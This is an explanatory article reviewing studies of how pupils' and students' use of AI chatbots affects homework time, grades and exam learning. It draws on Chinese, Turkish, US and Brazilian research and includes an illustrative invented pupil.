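AI use very likely caused much of the fall, but the size of the effect is less certain. Homework time fell by only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of total study time, which seems too little to lower exam scores by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils also used AI for smaller weekday tasks and learned less in class because they had practised less. Most AI users also finished faster than the fastest non-users, which is surprising. Pupils could copy homework from classmates long before chatbots existed, so some non-users should have been fast too. Monthly averages would hide a single copied assignment,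 but pupils who copied regularly would still appear fast. An independent team should repeat the analysis with the original data and, ideally, repeat the study in another country.

The entrance-exam results are weaker evidence. The researchers had only one or two scores per pupil, so they could not check whether users and non-users had been following the same trend.

### Which pupils lost most

Exam scores fell most among the strongest pupils, by 24% for those who had started in the top third against 16% for those in the bottom third. Scores fell more for younger pupils than for older ones (24% against 17%), and slightly more for boys than for girls (21.6% against 18.4%). Nearly all of the difference between boys and girls came from boys using AI for more hours. Scores fell by 27% in social sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese.

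The effect seems to be getting smaller. After five months of use, exam scores were about 25% lower in early 2023 but only 16% lower in June 2025. The loss also shrank among pupils who had started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI can't fully explain the smaller effect. Pupils or teachers may have adapted. But the total harm grew as more pupils started using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average score of all pupils in the county by 3.4% by June 2024 and by 9.9% a year later.

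*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay that calls AI a "cognitive cancer", overstates these results. It says pupils' performance fell overall by 24% in one kind of exam and 18% in another, but those figures cover only pupils who had used AI for two years or more. It also claims that about half of all pupils had handed their homework over to AI completely. The study found this among half of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months. Even if every user had used it that long, half of them would be only 40% of all pupils, because a fifth of pupils didn't use AI.

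More importantly, the essay is right that comparing only pupils who spent the same time on homework can hide harm from AI. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and some readers concluded that AI is harmless once study time is taken into account. But if AI leads a pupil to spend 30 minutes on homework instead of 60, comparing only pupils who spent 60 minutes leaves that pupil out. The result does suggest that pupils can use AI without learning less, although the researchers didn't find out why some pupils kept working for as long as before.

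### A pupil whose two marks move apart

Lin, an invented pupil, usually scores 70 out of 100 in both homework and exams. She spends 64 minutes on a set of mathematics problems and gets some wrong. Her teacher's corrections show her which steps she hasn't understood, and she practises those before the exam.

Then she starts copying the problems into a chatbot. If her scores change by the averages in the Chinese study, her homework mark rises to 82.6 and her exam mark falls to 56. She has 19 minutes more free time per assignment, but her teacher no longer sees her mistakes, and she no longer practises recalling the method. Her overall grade depends on how much each mark counts:

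| Weight of homework in the grade | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 69.3 |
| 20% | 70 | 61.3 |
| 0% | 70 | 56.0 |

If homework and exams count equally, Lin's grade falls by less than a point, so she and her parents have little reason to worry until she takes an entrance exam. Her homework mark has also become misleading. Among AI users in the Chinese study who scored above average on homework, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores.

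### University grades

Studies of university grades have produced mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined more than 500,000 grades at a large research university between 2018 and 2025. In courses with more tasks that AI can do, such as writing and coding, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, which implies an increase from about 43% to 56%. The increase was larger in courses where homework counted for more, as Lin's example would suggest.

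*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects of AI availability among 138,386 students between 2016 and 2025. Universities often graded more generously during the pandemic, just before ChatGPT came out, so the results changed depending on whether the researchers treated the pandemic's effect on grades as temporary or lasting. They also found that, since before ChatGPT, instructors had been moving away from assessments that AI can do, which could have limited any rise in grades.

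Neither study measures learning directly. Grades could rise because students hand in AI-written work or because AI has taught them something. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that pre-college test scores still predicted grades about as well as they used to, even in the courses most open to AI. If many weaker students were getting top grades by handing in AI text, that link should have weakened.

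### The Turkish experiment

Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the Chinese study because the researchers decide who gets AI. The best-known experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, PNAS, 2025), used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils took part in a study of practising mathematics with AI. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups, which used a plain chatbot, a tutoring version or only traditional resources such as the textbook. Teachers helped prepare the tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

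| Group | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | Little different |

If pupils with only a textbook had solved 3 practice problems out of 10, those with the plain chatbot would have solved about 4.4 and those with the tutor about 6.8. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but didn't clearly improve exam scores, so a good practice score is weak evidence of learning, even when the software withholds answers.

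PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot copied its answers without understanding them, even when the answers were wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils are less likely to learn a wrong method from them. But pupils who copy correct answers still miss the practice, and may find it harder to notice that they have learned nothing.

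### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes found that an ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. In spring 2025, they randomly assigned 211 Middlebury students to study with or without AI for up to 35 minutes. The topic was blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. All the students wrote an essay during that time and then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, both without AI.

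In the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of questions correctly, and those who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the advantage was 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain it. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so its smaller result is more trustworthy in that respect.

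Access to AI didn't change how long students worked, but they spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. Contractor and Reyes argue that a chatbot makes reading more productive because students can ask it about whatever they don't understand. If it also writes the essay, students lose a reason to understand the topic.

The essays fit this explanation. Students who used AI only to do the work for them handed in essays 1.50 SD better than those of the group without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were slightly worse. These students made up only about 9% of AI users, or roughly six people, so the result is little more than an illustration. Students also chose how to use AI, and those who delegated the work may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

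Students without AI thought it would have raised their second-test scores by 25.5 points. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9. Experience with AI may therefore help students judge its effect, which is a reason to take seriously the students in the Digital Education Council's survey who noticed that they retain less.

Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, learners who studied with AI scored an average of 0.19 SD higher on tests taken without it, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of these studies used specially designed or restricted software, so the average is a poor guide to how much a teenager learns from an ordinary chatbot at home. An early example is *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 participants. Those who received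 mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who received no help improved by 1.85%.

Strömberg and colleagues report that in a 2025 trial at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. This was a demanding test because it compared the tutor with good teaching, but Harvard students may be unusually motivated, and the tutor was specially designed to help them learn.

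Other recent trials found harm. In Brazil, Barcaui had business students learn about AI with or without unrestricted use of ChatGPT. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post, reports that the ChatGPT group remembered 11 percentage points less after about six weeks. It calls the trial clean but warns against generalising from it. The longer delay can't explain why this result differs from Middlebury's, because a gain that fades with time should shrink to zero rather than become a loss.

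### Practice skipped, feedback gained

The most useful experiments give everyone the same AI but steer some learners away from asking for answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four of them, steering improved later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The software or instructions pushed learners to do more of the thinking, for example by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. In one of the other two trials, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores, so reminding students to use AI well may not be enough.

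A simple calculation can reconcile most of these results. Treat learning as study time multiplied by what a student learns per minute. Suppose AI explanations raise learning per minute by 15%. At Middlebury, study time stayed the same, so students would learn 15% more. If study time instead falls by 30%, as homework time did in China, the result is

0.70 × 1.15 = 0.805

or about 20% less learning. At that rate, AI does harm whenever it cuts study time by more than about 13%. The 15% is only an example, and the calculation treats every minute of study as equal, although a minute of solving problems probably teaches more than a minute of copying. But it shows how an AI that explains things well can still leave students knowing less.

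Contractor and Reyes make the same distinction, and don't conclude from their trial that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. Students in their laboratory had little else to do with the time they saved, whereas a pupil who finishes homework 19 minutes early at home can spend that time playing football.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* makes the related criticism that many organisations have carefully tested AI tools designed for education while pupils have started using general chatbots on their own. Strömberg and colleagues note that free or cheap tutoring tools already exist in China, but most pupils in their study chose software that gives quick answers.

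The three researchers suggest giving closed-book exams more weight, telling pupils about the long-term harm of having a chatbot do their homework, and having parents and teachers monitor effort instead of homework scores. Supervising homework would help most if pupils leave it to a chatbot because nobody is watching. If they don't know how to learn with a chatbot, making them spend an hour with one might achieve little.

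Schools could test this by randomly assigning some classes to do their homework under supervision at school for a year. That would be easier than banning AI at home for randomly chosen pupils, who could still open a chatbot on a phone.
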